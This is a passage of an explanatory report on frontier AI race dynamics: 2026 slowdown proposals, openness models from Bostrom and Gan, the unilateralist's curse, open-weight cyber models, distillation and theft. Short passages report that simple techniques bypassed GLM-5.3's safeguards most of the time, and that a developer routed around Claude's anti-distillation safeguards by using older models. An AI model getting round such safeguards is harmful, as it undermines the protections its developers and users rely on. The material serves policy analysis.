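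Among earlier attempts at self-regulation, an inspection body run by the American nuclear power industry is generally considered more successful than a safety programme run by chemical companies. One possible reason is that a government regulator can monitor the nuclear body and impose penalties.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reports that the statement urged the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development. The signatories asked for a means of slowing down, a more modest demand than an immediate pause.

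On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to improve AI models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to that of its employees. They check that it follows its own safety practices, and report incidents.
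2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would also adopt outside evaluators, and Hassabis and Elon Musk expressed support for slowing down.

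Musk's position was weaker than it first appeared. He added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities might reduce misuse, but it would widen the gap between internal and public models, making it harder for rivals to see whether anyone had slowed down.

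*Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag, but they would do so only if their findings reached rivals or a body that can respond. Checking that a company follows its own safety practices doesn't show rivals how fast it is advancing. An evaluator could confirm that a company was keeping to an agreed pace without publishing the company's exact capabilities, since publishing them might alarm a close rival.

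In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race he wants to slow. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would protect Anthropic's lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, however, the leader waits for its rival to catch up.

Governments were less receptive than the companies. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei himself said that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

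That condition limits how long American companies could hold back alone. Epoch AI found that Chinese developers were an average of seven months behind American ones. If that were the gap when American companies cut their speed in half, Chinese developers continuing at full speed would catch up in about 14 months. They might take longer if they depend on learning from American models.

METR's review in November gave outsiders a clearer view of one company, but McCandlish said that it was separate from the promised embedded evaluators and had begun well before the promise. The review found that the company's work was accelerating. Amodei made his call while METR was still conducting the review, so the finding is a poor test of whether the call changed anything.

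Also in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them. Amodei said the company had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Sacrifices like these could build trust if rivals could verify them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but objects that it also encourages others to race by racing to build superintelligence.

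## Sharing capability research with rivals

When a developer publishes its capability research, its rivals catch up faster, but every developer also has less to gain from racing to do such research. Which effect is stronger depends on how much developers publish, how soon, and whether all of them do it.

### How openness can use up a lead

Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, warns that openness could be dangerous in the last stages of a race. Bostrom published a peer-reviewed version in the journal *Global Policy* in 2017. By openness he mainly means releasing source code and publishing scientific ideas as promptly as is practicable. His argument has four steps:

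1. Openness probably speeds up AI progress, because developers can build on one another's work instead of repeating it.
2. It also brings developers closer together. If they all have the same algorithms, only computing power and data still set them apart, so more of them can work near the frontier.
3. A leader with close rivals cannot stop to make its system safe, or settle for a safer but weaker system, without losing its lead.
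4. If many rivals are close behind, at least one of them will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards.

Bostrom imagines a safety mechanism that takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system works. A leader nine months ahead can do this work and stay in front, but if publication has cut its lead to three months, a rival will pass it halfway through. Between early 2024 and June 2026, no company led Epoch AI's index for much longer than six months, so any leader that paused for that long would probably have lost its place.

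The claim about speed is the least certain. Bostrom thinks that a single developer's decision to publish more would probably speed up progress. He is unsure about the effect of a rule requiring all developers to do so, because a company that cannot profit from its ideas may spend less on finding them. He expects openness to have only a modest effect on speed. Even a modest speedup could leave safety research behind, since safety researchers already publish much of their work and would gain less from more openness.

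Each additional rival raises the risk that someone is reckless, and this is the risk that depends most on the number of rivals. The leader's freedom to stop depends more on the size of its lead, because one close rival is enough to take that freedom away. A monopolist has no one to race against, but it may create its first rivals by publishing its research.

Secrecy also gives a developer a shorter lead when it has more rivals. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) measures the effect of withholding a model by how long it delays each actor, and the same approach works for research. Suppose each rival would rediscover a secret method after 12 months on average, independently and at a constant rate. The first rediscovery would come after an average of 12 months with one rival, four months with three, and about five weeks with ten.

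### Reasons for openness

Openness makes it less likely that one developer will gain enough power to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI in 2015, saying that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". Bostrom accepts that openness would spread power, but he worries that if the technology makes attack easier than defence, someone is more likely to use it destructively as more independent actors have it.

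Openness would still spread power unevenly. When everyone has the same algorithms, computing power matters more, which favours governments and rich companies. But small teams also gain if the last missing piece is an idea. Suppose AGI requires ten key ideas, and a small team has a 50 per cent chance of finding each one in the time available. Under a simple formula in Bostrom's paper, a team twice as large has a 75 per cent chance for each. If all research is secret, the larger team is 58 times as likely to find all ten (5.6 per cent against 0.1). If others have published nine, the larger team is only 1.5 times as likely to find the tenth.

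Outsiders who can examine a system may also notice dangers that its developers miss. Bostrom suggests that developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because they get less objective feedback on safety. Outsiders may be more willing than the developers to work on safety, which benefits everyone. An unusually careful developer could lose by admitting less careful contributors, but Bostrom notes that most groups will believe they are unusually careful.

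Finally, a developer that expects to share in a rival's success has less reason to race. A lasting commitment to openness could create that expectation. Bostrom also considers a policy of publishing early findings, which would have spread anyway, and stopping before the final stage. This avoids much of the danger, but a developer that can stop publishing at any time has not committed itself to sharing. OpenAI, for example, began with openness as part of its identity but now keeps the weights of its leading models secret.

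Bostrom tentatively concludes that openness about science and code would probably increase the risk of an existential catastrophe if it continued into the final stages of AI development. People who prioritize those alive today might judge differently, because almost 1 per cent of the world's population dies each year and some of those people might live longer if advanced AI arrived sooner.

### If every lab publishes everything at once

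Gan reaches the opposite conclusion about a more extreme kind of openness. In his model of competing labs, if every lab publishes all its capability findings immediately, they all work from a single shared frontier. That frontier advances at a speed set by the labs' average research spending, and they all reach the end of the takeoff period together.

Sharing capability research removes the competition for the prize, because each discovery advances every lab equally. If there are three labs, each has a one-in-three chance of winning, however much research it does.

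Sharing findings also makes each lab take into account all the danger its research adds. Extra research by one lab adds danger for every lab, but if the findings stay private, it brings forward only that lab's own payoff. Sharing the findings brings every lab's payoff forward by the same amount and exposes every lab to the same added danger, so research that is worth the risk for one lab is worth it for all of them.

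The table applies Gan's figures to a case with three labs, one of which is considering doing enough extra research to bring its own frontier forward by a month. V is how much total hazard would fall if every lab took a month longer. The middle column shows what happens if findings stay private but arriving early no longer helps a lab win the prize.

| | Private findings | Private findings, no contest | All findings published at once |
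|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from an earlier payoff | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.08% |
| Gain from a better chance of the prize | 2.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Cost in added hazard | V/3 | V/3 | V/3 |
| Value of V at which gain equals cost | 8.3% | 0.75% | 0.25% |
| Computing spent on capability research | 50% | 0.33% | 0.06% |
| Probability of catastrophe | 75% | 12% | 6% |

When labs publish, the extra research advances the shared frontier by only a third of a month, so the gain from an earlier payoff is a third of 0.25 per cent. The labs slow to the same pace as under a common rule, although nobody has imposed one.

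If labs publish all their findings, the number of labs does not affect the pace. A lab requires a 0.25 per cent reduction in hazard to accept a month's delay, however many labs there are, because adding labs reduces what a lab gains and what it loses in the same proportion. If findings are private, each added lab raises the reduction a lab requires.

The result determines only the labs' average amount of research, so one lab could do most of the work while the others did almost none. Gan also assumes that customers' payments during the takeoff don't affect the labs' decisions. A company that needed to improve its products to pay its bills might slow down much less.

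### Delays, secrets and foreign rivals

A lab that delays publication keeps its head start until it publishes. In Gan's contest, a lab that finishes one month ahead of two level rivals has a 35 per cent chance of winning the prize instead of 33 per cent, and one that finishes six months ahead has a 44 per cent chance. A delay of the same length also hides more progress near the end. At full speed, the labs cover the second half of the capability range in about the last three of 18 months, and Gan places three-quarters of the hazard in that half. A lab that published three months late could therefore keep that half of the progress to itself.

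Private research brings back a reason to hurry, and the effect grows with the number of labs. Suppose a lab gets a small private benefit *g* from each month of progress it achieves by its own effort, perhaps because it can apply its own findings better than anyone else can. Adding this to Gan's condition gives:

V = r + Ng

Here *r* is the discount rate, 0.25 per cent a month, and *N* is the number of labs. If *g* is 0.1 per cent, three labs will each accept a month's delay only if it reduces the hazard by at least 0.55 per cent. With ten labs, the reduction must be at least 1.25 per cent. Each of the ten bears only a small share of the hazard, so even a slight private advantage outweighs it.

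To satisfy Gan's condition, developers would also have to publish what they learn from unreleased models, which they now mostly keep to themselves.

Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, which may be the largest problem. A foreign lab could read everything the domestic labs published while keeping its own discoveries secret. If the domestic labs slowed as much as the model predicts, the foreign lab could soon overtake them. Gan notes that labs wanting to share findings only within one country would need to limit foreign access. They would have to exchange findings confidentially instead of publishing them. The hazard in his model also covers only the labs' loss of control over their own systems, so it excludes the risk that outsiders might misuse what the labs publish.

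In this model, more safety work does not remove the need to end the race between labs. If every lab had to raise the share of its computing spent on safety from 5 to 25 per cent, racing labs would also raise the share spent on capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. The probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 per cent, because arriving first would still give a lab a better chance of the prize.

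### Partial and complete openness

Bostrom and Gan disagree mainly because they consider different kinds of openness. Bostrom analyses a race in which publication brings developers close together but one can still win, perhaps because it has more computing power or adds the last idea itself. A leader that publishes gives up the time it could have used for safety work, and its rivals still have a reason to hurry. In Gan's ideal case, no lab can win by hurrying. The labs also start level and have equal computing power, so none has a lead to lose by publishing.

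A partly open race can therefore be more dangerous than a secret race with a clear leader or a race in which everyone publishes everything. If a developer has a long lead and intends to use it for safety work, publishing most of its research could be worse than publishing none.

The two arguments are connected by Bostrom's remark that a rule requiring openness could reduce spending on research. He discusses this mostly as an economic cost, but in Gan's model the reduced spending is why a catastrophe becomes less likely.

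AI development in late 2026 was much closer to Bostrom's case. The leading companies kept their best models' weights and many of their methods private, while several followers released weights. A developer can release weights only after training a model, and the weights do not reveal everything the developer learned in training it. Releasing more weights would therefore not bring the race close to Gan's ideal case.

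### When publishing pays

A developer may publish its research to get ahead of its rivals. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models a race in which each developer decides whether to make its work open. If it does, outsiders help by fixing bugs, improving the model or applying for jobs, but rivals can also use the work. Each developer wants its progress to exceed its best rival's by as much as possible, so it publishes only if outsiders' help would add more to its own progress than publishing would add to its best rival's.

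The table gives an invented example in which developers A, B and C have made progress of 100, 95 and 80. In each row, the other two publish nothing.

| Who publishes | Community's help | What rivals gain | Position against its best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | B gains 6, C gains 10 | from 5 ahead to 2 ahead |
| B | 3 | A gains 2, C gains 6 | from 5 behind to 4 behind |
| C | 3 | A gains 1, B gains 2 | from 20 behind to 18 behind |

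A keeps its work secret, while B and C publish. This is also a Nash equilibrium, since none of the three would gain by changing only its own choice. Mladenovic and colleagues argue that developers far behind have the most reason to publish, because their work teaches the leaders little.

This matches the 2026 split between followers that published weights and leaders that did not. But followers may have other motives. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) discusses openness as a way to cut costs or win customers who care about price.

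An extra developer can change whether a leader publishes its research. Suppose A's progress is 100 and B's is 95, and full publication would add 4 to A's and 2 to B's. A's lead would grow from 5 to 7, so it publishes. Now add C, whose progress of 90 would rise by 10. C would overtake B and reach 100, which would cut A's lead to 4, so A would rather publish nothing than everything. If A can publish part of its work and all the gains are proportional to the share published, its best choice is to publish five-eighths, which brings C level with B. Further developers affect A's choice only if publication would lift one of them past A's closest rival.

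Mladenovic and colleagues include no catastrophe in their model and treat total scientific progress as the social goal, so the model can help predict who will publish but not whether publishing is safe. They also point out that rules meant to encourage openness, such as exemptions in the European Union's AI Act, don't necessarily account for a developer's place in the race. In the example above, an extra benefit of 1 for publishing would not change A's decision, and B and C would publish without it.

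### Trading technology for restraint

A leader can also share part of its research in return for a concession. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, analyses such a bargain between two states. The leader gives the laggard some of its discoveries, and the laggard stops its own research.

In each period of the model, a state decides whether to pay for research. Research may produce a discovery, and it may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery by the leading state may be transformative AI, which ends the race. The winner then benefits in every later period, and the loser is harmed.

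Under the bargain, the leader passes on one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between the two states stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard does any research, the bargain ends and they race. While the bargain lasts, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets new technology without paying for the research or repeating the leader's mistakes. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

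Whether the two states keep the bargain depends on the gap between them. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples:

| Gap in discoveries | Leader prefers | Laggard prefers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the bargain | to race | race |
| 2 | the bargain | the bargain | bargain |
| 3 or more | to race | the bargain | race |

A laggard only one discovery behind won't give up, because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader. When the laggard is three discoveries behind, the leader would rather keep its discoveries to itself, because it is very likely to win anyway. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

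The gap needed for cooperation depends on how much each ordinary discovery is worth. If each is worth little, a laggard far enough behind stops racing with or without a bargain, so a large gap is enough. If each is worth a great deal, no gap leads to cooperation. If the value lies between these extremes and the stakes of winning are high, the gap must be neither too small nor too large. Higher stakes can make cooperation easier. In the example, losing the race lowers a developer's payoff by 4 in every period. If the loss were only 1, the leader would refuse the bargain at every gap, because it would have less reason to make concessions in return for certainty.

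A leader that wants a laggard to stop its research may do better to offer technology than money. If the leader pays the laggard to stop, the gap widens until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the money and race while it still can. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its word. But if the leader shares too much, a moderately hostile laggard may use a risky technology once it catches up, as *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes, which is the danger the leader wanted to prevent.

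The bargain can survive some secrecy. Even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing research, the laggard may not benefit from cheating, because research is costly and an accident would reveal the cheating. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can instead share one at fixed intervals. The arrangement may then collapse through bad luck, because the laggard cannot tell a leader with nothing new to share from one that is cheating.

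Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United Nations General Assembly approved in 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Countries without such weapons objected, including several that American intelligence had judged able to build them within a decade, and they won a promise of access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could develop nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

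This number makes the treaty look like stronger evidence than it is. Some countries also had security guarantees, and one historian disputes that the United States intended a trade. Studies have found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, although one also found that countries that joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. Much of what a country learns from civilian nuclear work is also useful for weapons, and ordinary AI research is likely to help with AGI in the same way.

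If the bargain holds, it also guarantees that only the leader will control transformative AI. Stafford and Trager calculate only whether the two states would accept the bargain, and acknowledge that other countries might want a stricter or looser agreement.

### A third developer and a tenth

Stafford and Trager's model has only two players. They argue that some of the same problems arise among many states, and point out that the nuclear treaty is in effect a bargain between two groups, but they leave a model with more players to later work.

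Each added laggard would make shared technology less valuable to each developer. In the two-state model, each state gets half the value of any discovery they share. If larger groups also split the value equally, a leader that shared with nine laggards would give up 90 per cent of a discovery's value, instead of 50 per cent with a single laggard, and each laggard would receive 10 per cent instead of 50 per cent.

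The leader would also gain more from restraint, because it would avoid the accidents of nine developers instead of one. In the numerical example, each developer doing research causes each of the others expected damage of 0.25 per period, so the nine together would cause the leader expected damage of 2.25 per period.

A third developer could join the deal fairly easily if it were about as far behind the leader as the other laggard. If it were closer, it might prefer to race. The leader could then no longer be sure of finishing first, and the laggard that had stopped its research would risk losing to both. Among ten developers, a few would probably be too close to the leader to give up, and several would be too far behind for the leader to bother trading discoveries for their agreement to stop. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were nearly level, so neither had much reason to stop in return for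 the other's older discoveries.

Having more suppliers also makes it harder to trade technology for promises of restraint, because a laggard has no need to promise anything if it can get similar technology from someone who asks for nothing. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, most of the major suppliers of civilian nuclear technology began to require recipients to join non-proliferation agreements. Two or three AI developers might be able to coordinate in this way, but a single developer that publishes its weights and methods could undercut them all. Ten possible suppliers would probably need to reach an agreement among themselves before they could offer the laggards a bargain.

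## Dangerous capabilities in more hands

A developer that finds a dangerous capability can contain it only if everyone else who has it also keeps it secret, because any one of them can release it and nobody can recall it afterwards. The risk of release therefore grows with the number of holders, even if they are not racing and all of them mean well.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a group of altruistic holders who decide separately whether to release something. Each releases it only if it expects more good than harm. Each may be mistaken, and the most optimistic one decides for the whole group. If the release would be harmful and each of *N* holders independently has a probability *p* of believing otherwise, the probability that at least one releases it is:

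1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each holder independently has a 5 per cent probability (*p*) of causing a release, the probability of at least one release is 5 per cent with one holder, 23 per cent with five and 64 per cent with twenty. Independent accidents follow the same formula, but the releases described here don't result from carelessness.

In the paper, *p* depends on how harmful the release would be. Each holder's estimate is the true value plus a normally distributed error. The table, calculated from this model, gives the probability of release when the true value is below zero by one, two or three standard deviations of the error.

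| True value of release | One holder | Five holders | Twenty holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 97% |
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 37% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3% |

Additional developers with a capability matter most when people can disagree about whether it is harmful. Many AI capabilities are like this. For example, a model that finds software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them.

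Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then staff at an American magazine, *The Progressive*, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Counting only the governments would have understated the risk of disclosure, since the magazine's staff were never official holders of the secret.

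### When the holders are not independent

AI developers may misjudge a release in the same way, just as they may make the same technical mistakes. If there is a 50 per cent chance that all twenty holders make the same judgement, and they otherwise judge independently, the probability of release is 35 per cent, compared with 64 per cent if they always judge independently. That is still seven times the probability with one holder.

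Holders who know about the unilateralist's curse can also correct for it. Each can estimate the value of a release on the assumption that all the others have decided against it. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, four holders do best if each releases only when its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. For a release with a true value of −1, this rule cuts the probability that at least one of them goes ahead from 50 to 9 per cent. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse depends on how agents reason, and that people are wrong to treat it as a flaw in any group of agents. But to make the correction, a holder needs to know roughly how many others there are, and AI developers may not know which of their rivals have made the same discovery.

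Developers also differ in how likely they are to publish a capability, and whether one of them has a policy of publishing matters more than how many there are. If four developers each have a 1 per cent chance of publishing a capability, the probability that at least one does is about 4 per cent. Adding a fifth with a 90 per cent chance raises it to about 90 per cent. A developer that gives away its model weights to win customers is like the fifth.

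### Suppressing what people should know

A holder can also make the opposite mistake and withhold something that people need to know. If any holder can publish, the information is less likely to stay hidden when there are more holders. Suppose each holder has a 50 per cent chance of wrongly staying silent about a danger. A single holder would suppress the information half the time, but five holders deciding independently would all stay silent only about 3 per cent of the time.

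If publication needs everyone's consent, adding holders instead makes a useful release more likely to be blocked. If each holder has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly vetoing the release, five holders block it 23 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and give vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example.

A majority vote protects against both errors. If each of five holders independently errs 5 per cent of the time, the majority errs only about 0.1 per cent of the time. But Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to act may be skewed, because others may have given up the ability after deciding the project was a bad idea. A vote among AGI developers would leave out everyone who chose not to build AGI, as well as the public. The vote would also fail if one developer ignored the result.

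Bostrom and colleagues propose that holders defer to the group in some such way, but they acknowledge apparent counterexamples in history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most of his colleagues with access would probably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against their proposal. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember unilateral acts that turned out well better than those that turned out badly. Ellsberg's leak was also closer to a warning than to a weapon design. Society can correct a false alarm but can't undo the publication of a working method for mass killing, so the case for deferring to others is stronger for dangerous capabilities.

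### Open weights

In the summer of 2026, the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks changed twice in about two months. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. By 23 July, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its British counterpart had published a joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which CAISI found to be more capable than GLM-5.2. Z.ai retook the lead with GLM-5.3, launched in August.

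More developers make dangerous capabilities more likely to reach the public, because the public gets the best model that any of them publishes. If Z.ai had not published GLM-5.3, the public would still have had Kimi K3 and could have waited for the next release from Moonshot or DeepSeek.

The AI security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. This was Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. The gap was much smaller in Anthropic's own tests, where GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos.

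Safeguards did little to limit who could use these abilities. GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks in Irregular's tests. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, but Irregular's results also suggest that the model's safeguards are weak.

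### Published methods

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that a published method most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the method but not to discover it themselves. A scientific insight is most useful to experts who had almost reached it, code is most useful to less skilled people, and model weights are most useful to people who cannot afford to train a model.

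The United States published the Smyth Report, an official account of its atomic bomb programme, five days after dropping the first bomb on Japan. The report deliberately left out important details, but Soviet engineers still used it as a checklist of problems to solve and as a textbook for thousands of new recruits. General Leslie Groves, who directed the programme, cared most about protecting advanced technical secrets, while his critics thought the general outline would save a rival more time. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a historian of the period judges that the critics were more right than wrong.

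With more developers, more teams can discover a method and decide to publish it. Each can also argue that its decision makes little difference because someone else will publish soon. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument and think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. When there are many developers, the argument is more likely to be true for any one of them, but it also does more harm if they all act on it.

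### Imitation through a model's answers

Distillation lets a follower learn from a model whose weights and methods remain secret. Many companies do this legitimately with their own models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). By October it had named seven developers. The table gives its figures for four of them, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

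| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | more than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | more than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | more than 12 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | more than 3.4 million | June and July |

The American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six developers that it says distilled versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and calls distillation the core of their strategy. The agencies think distillation greatly shortened development and lowered its cost. Both Anthropic and the American government have an interest in this account being believed, and Moonshot has denied building its models this way.

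Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had become common in industry, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Reuters also reported that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing.

A trailing developer needs only one good model to learn from, so each additional leading developer gives it another chance. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports Anthropic's claim that Z.ai tried to learn cyber skills from Claude Fable 5 while developing GLM-5.3. According to Anthropic, when the safeguards spoiled the results, Z.ai turned to an older Claude model and to another company's model.

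Anthropic estimates that its newer defences cut distillation by 90 to 99 per cent. DeepSeek and Moonshot then reportedly turned to GPT-6 Astra, which was easier to copy from. This claim rests on anonymous sources, and IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that no one has published technical records to confirm it. If it is true, the defences protected Anthropic's own models far more than they slowed the spread of capabilities.

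A monopolist with the same defences against distillation would have prevented most of it. Competition also makes these defences more expensive, because customers who are turned away can take their money to a rival leading developer. Anthropic said it had turned away significant revenue from customers who were distilling its models.

### Theft and staff who move

The best-documented case of theft is that of the American atomic bomb. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* reports that spies gave the Soviet Union about 10,000 pages of technical material. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall were especially important. The Soviets received the plutonium bomb's design from two sources, which reassured them that it was genuine, and they copied it for their first test in 1949.

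The United States had a monopoly when the spies were at work. Even within a single project, anyone with access could leak information, so the unilateralist's curse applies to employees as well as companies. Hall offered to help the Soviet Union at 19 because he thought it should not be at the mercy of other countries that had the bomb. Merging AI developers would leave fewer companies to steal from, but it would reduce the number of potential leakers only if fewer people had access.

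More developers give thieves more targets, and secrecy about a capability is only as good as the security of the least secure developer that has it. Spying sped up the Soviet atomic bomb only slightly, and the Soviet Union would probably have built one within a few years anyway. But leads in AI last months, so even a slight speedup could eliminate one. According to the essay, espionage also makes rivals more hostile, which raises the risk in most race models.

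Some knowledge, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which ideas will work, is difficult to steal because nobody has written it down. Staff who change employers can take this knowledge with them. The Soviet Union made little use of the spies it brought home because it did not fully trust them, but companies usually trust the researchers they hire from rivals.

A researcher who leaves a monopoly must start a company or find other work, but if there are ten developers, nine others could hire that person. Departures can also create new developers, as when former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic and people from Google founded Discovery Loop. We can't tell from these cases how much dangerous knowledge moved. Strict secrecy might slow such movement, but it can also drive scientists away from careful projects, and a developer with many competitors has more reason to fear losing them.

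### When publication helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote in response to a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Two master's students soon made and published their own version, partly to show that the delay was futile. Critics of OpenAI borrowed an argument from computer security, where researchers usually publish software flaws after giving the maker time to fix them.

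Shevlane and Dafoe argue that this practice works because of particular features of software. Publication helps defenders if they didn't already know about the problem, if they can use the information, and if a good remedy exists and spreads cheaply. These conditions vary widely between fields:

| Published knowledge | What defenders can do |
|---|---|
| A software flaw | Write a patch, often within weeks, and send it to users automatically |
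| How to copy a building's master key | Replace the locks, one building at a time |
| How to make a new virus | Develop a vaccine, if one is possible; there is still none for HIV |
| How to enrich uranium | Very little; the design of a centrifuge does not help anyone build a shelter |

Shevlane and Dafoe expected much AI misuse to be harder to fix than software flaws, because it exploits ordinary habits. Criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone, and no patch can stop people from recognising each other by voice. Detectors help only in part, since an attacker can train a system to evade them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases. They left out other benefits of publication, such as economic growth, so even a release that harms security might be worthwhile overall.

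Evidence from 2026 supports their view that software is relatively easy to defend. Once defenders find and repair a vulnerability, attackers can no longer exploit it. Trusted organisations used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity and some about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

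But releasing a model that finds flaws differs from publishing a single flaw, because an attacker who has the model can keep looking for others after one is patched. Finding a flaw is also only the first step in repairing it. The totals come from the companies that built the models and do not measure how many attacks the models caused or prevented. Shevlane and Dafoe's broader conclusion about AI remains largely untested.

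### How long restraint lasts

Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 tested how much one developer can achieve by withholding a model. Four months later, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai tested the model with selected security partners for two weeks, then released the weights under a licence that lets almost anyone use them. Anthropic's tests suggest that GLM-5.3 was roughly as capable as Mythos Preview. If so, Anthropic's restriction protected the public from such a model for about four months.

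Those months gave defenders time to find thousands of flaws, but apparently not most of them, since Z.ai still reported more than 2,000 in August. Z.ai's list may cover software that Anthropic's partners had not examined, so it does not directly measure how many flaws they missed.

Withholding Mythos Preview did not stop others from learning related skills from commercially available models. Z.ai, for example, reportedly used an older Claude model as one of its sources. A developer that restricts only its strongest system may therefore still let others use its weaker models to make progress toward the same capabilities.

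OpenAI also restricted the advanced cyber features of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. At the end of October, GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model Irregular had tested, was still far behind Astra. The restriction had therefore lasted at least a month without an open equivalent that Irregular knew of. How long this continues will depend on how soon other developers catch up and what access they then allow to their models.

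How long a leader's restriction of a dangerous capability offers protection depends heavily on whether followers restrict it too. Suppose that a new follower reaches the capability every two months, starting two months after the leader. If none of the followers restrict it, the protection lasts two months. If each has a 50 per cent chance of restricting it, the protection lasts four months on average, and if the chance is 90 per cent, the average is 20 months. Doubling the number of followers, so that one arrives every month, halves these times.

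How much a delay helps depends on how defenders use it. Four months is enough to write many software patches, but it would do little against a threat that takes years to prepare for. Restricting access also lets the developer choose who can defend themselves first. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software may have to wait until the open model is released, when attackers get it too.

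### What is known about biological misuse

We can infer little about biological weapons from the evidence on cyberattacks. A tester can run a cyberattack on a simulated network and see whether it works. A biological attack also requires materials, equipment and manual skill, and a tester can't judge from a model's written answers whether a beginner could carry them out. The 2022 experiment that generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons on a computer did not test whether anyone could make them.

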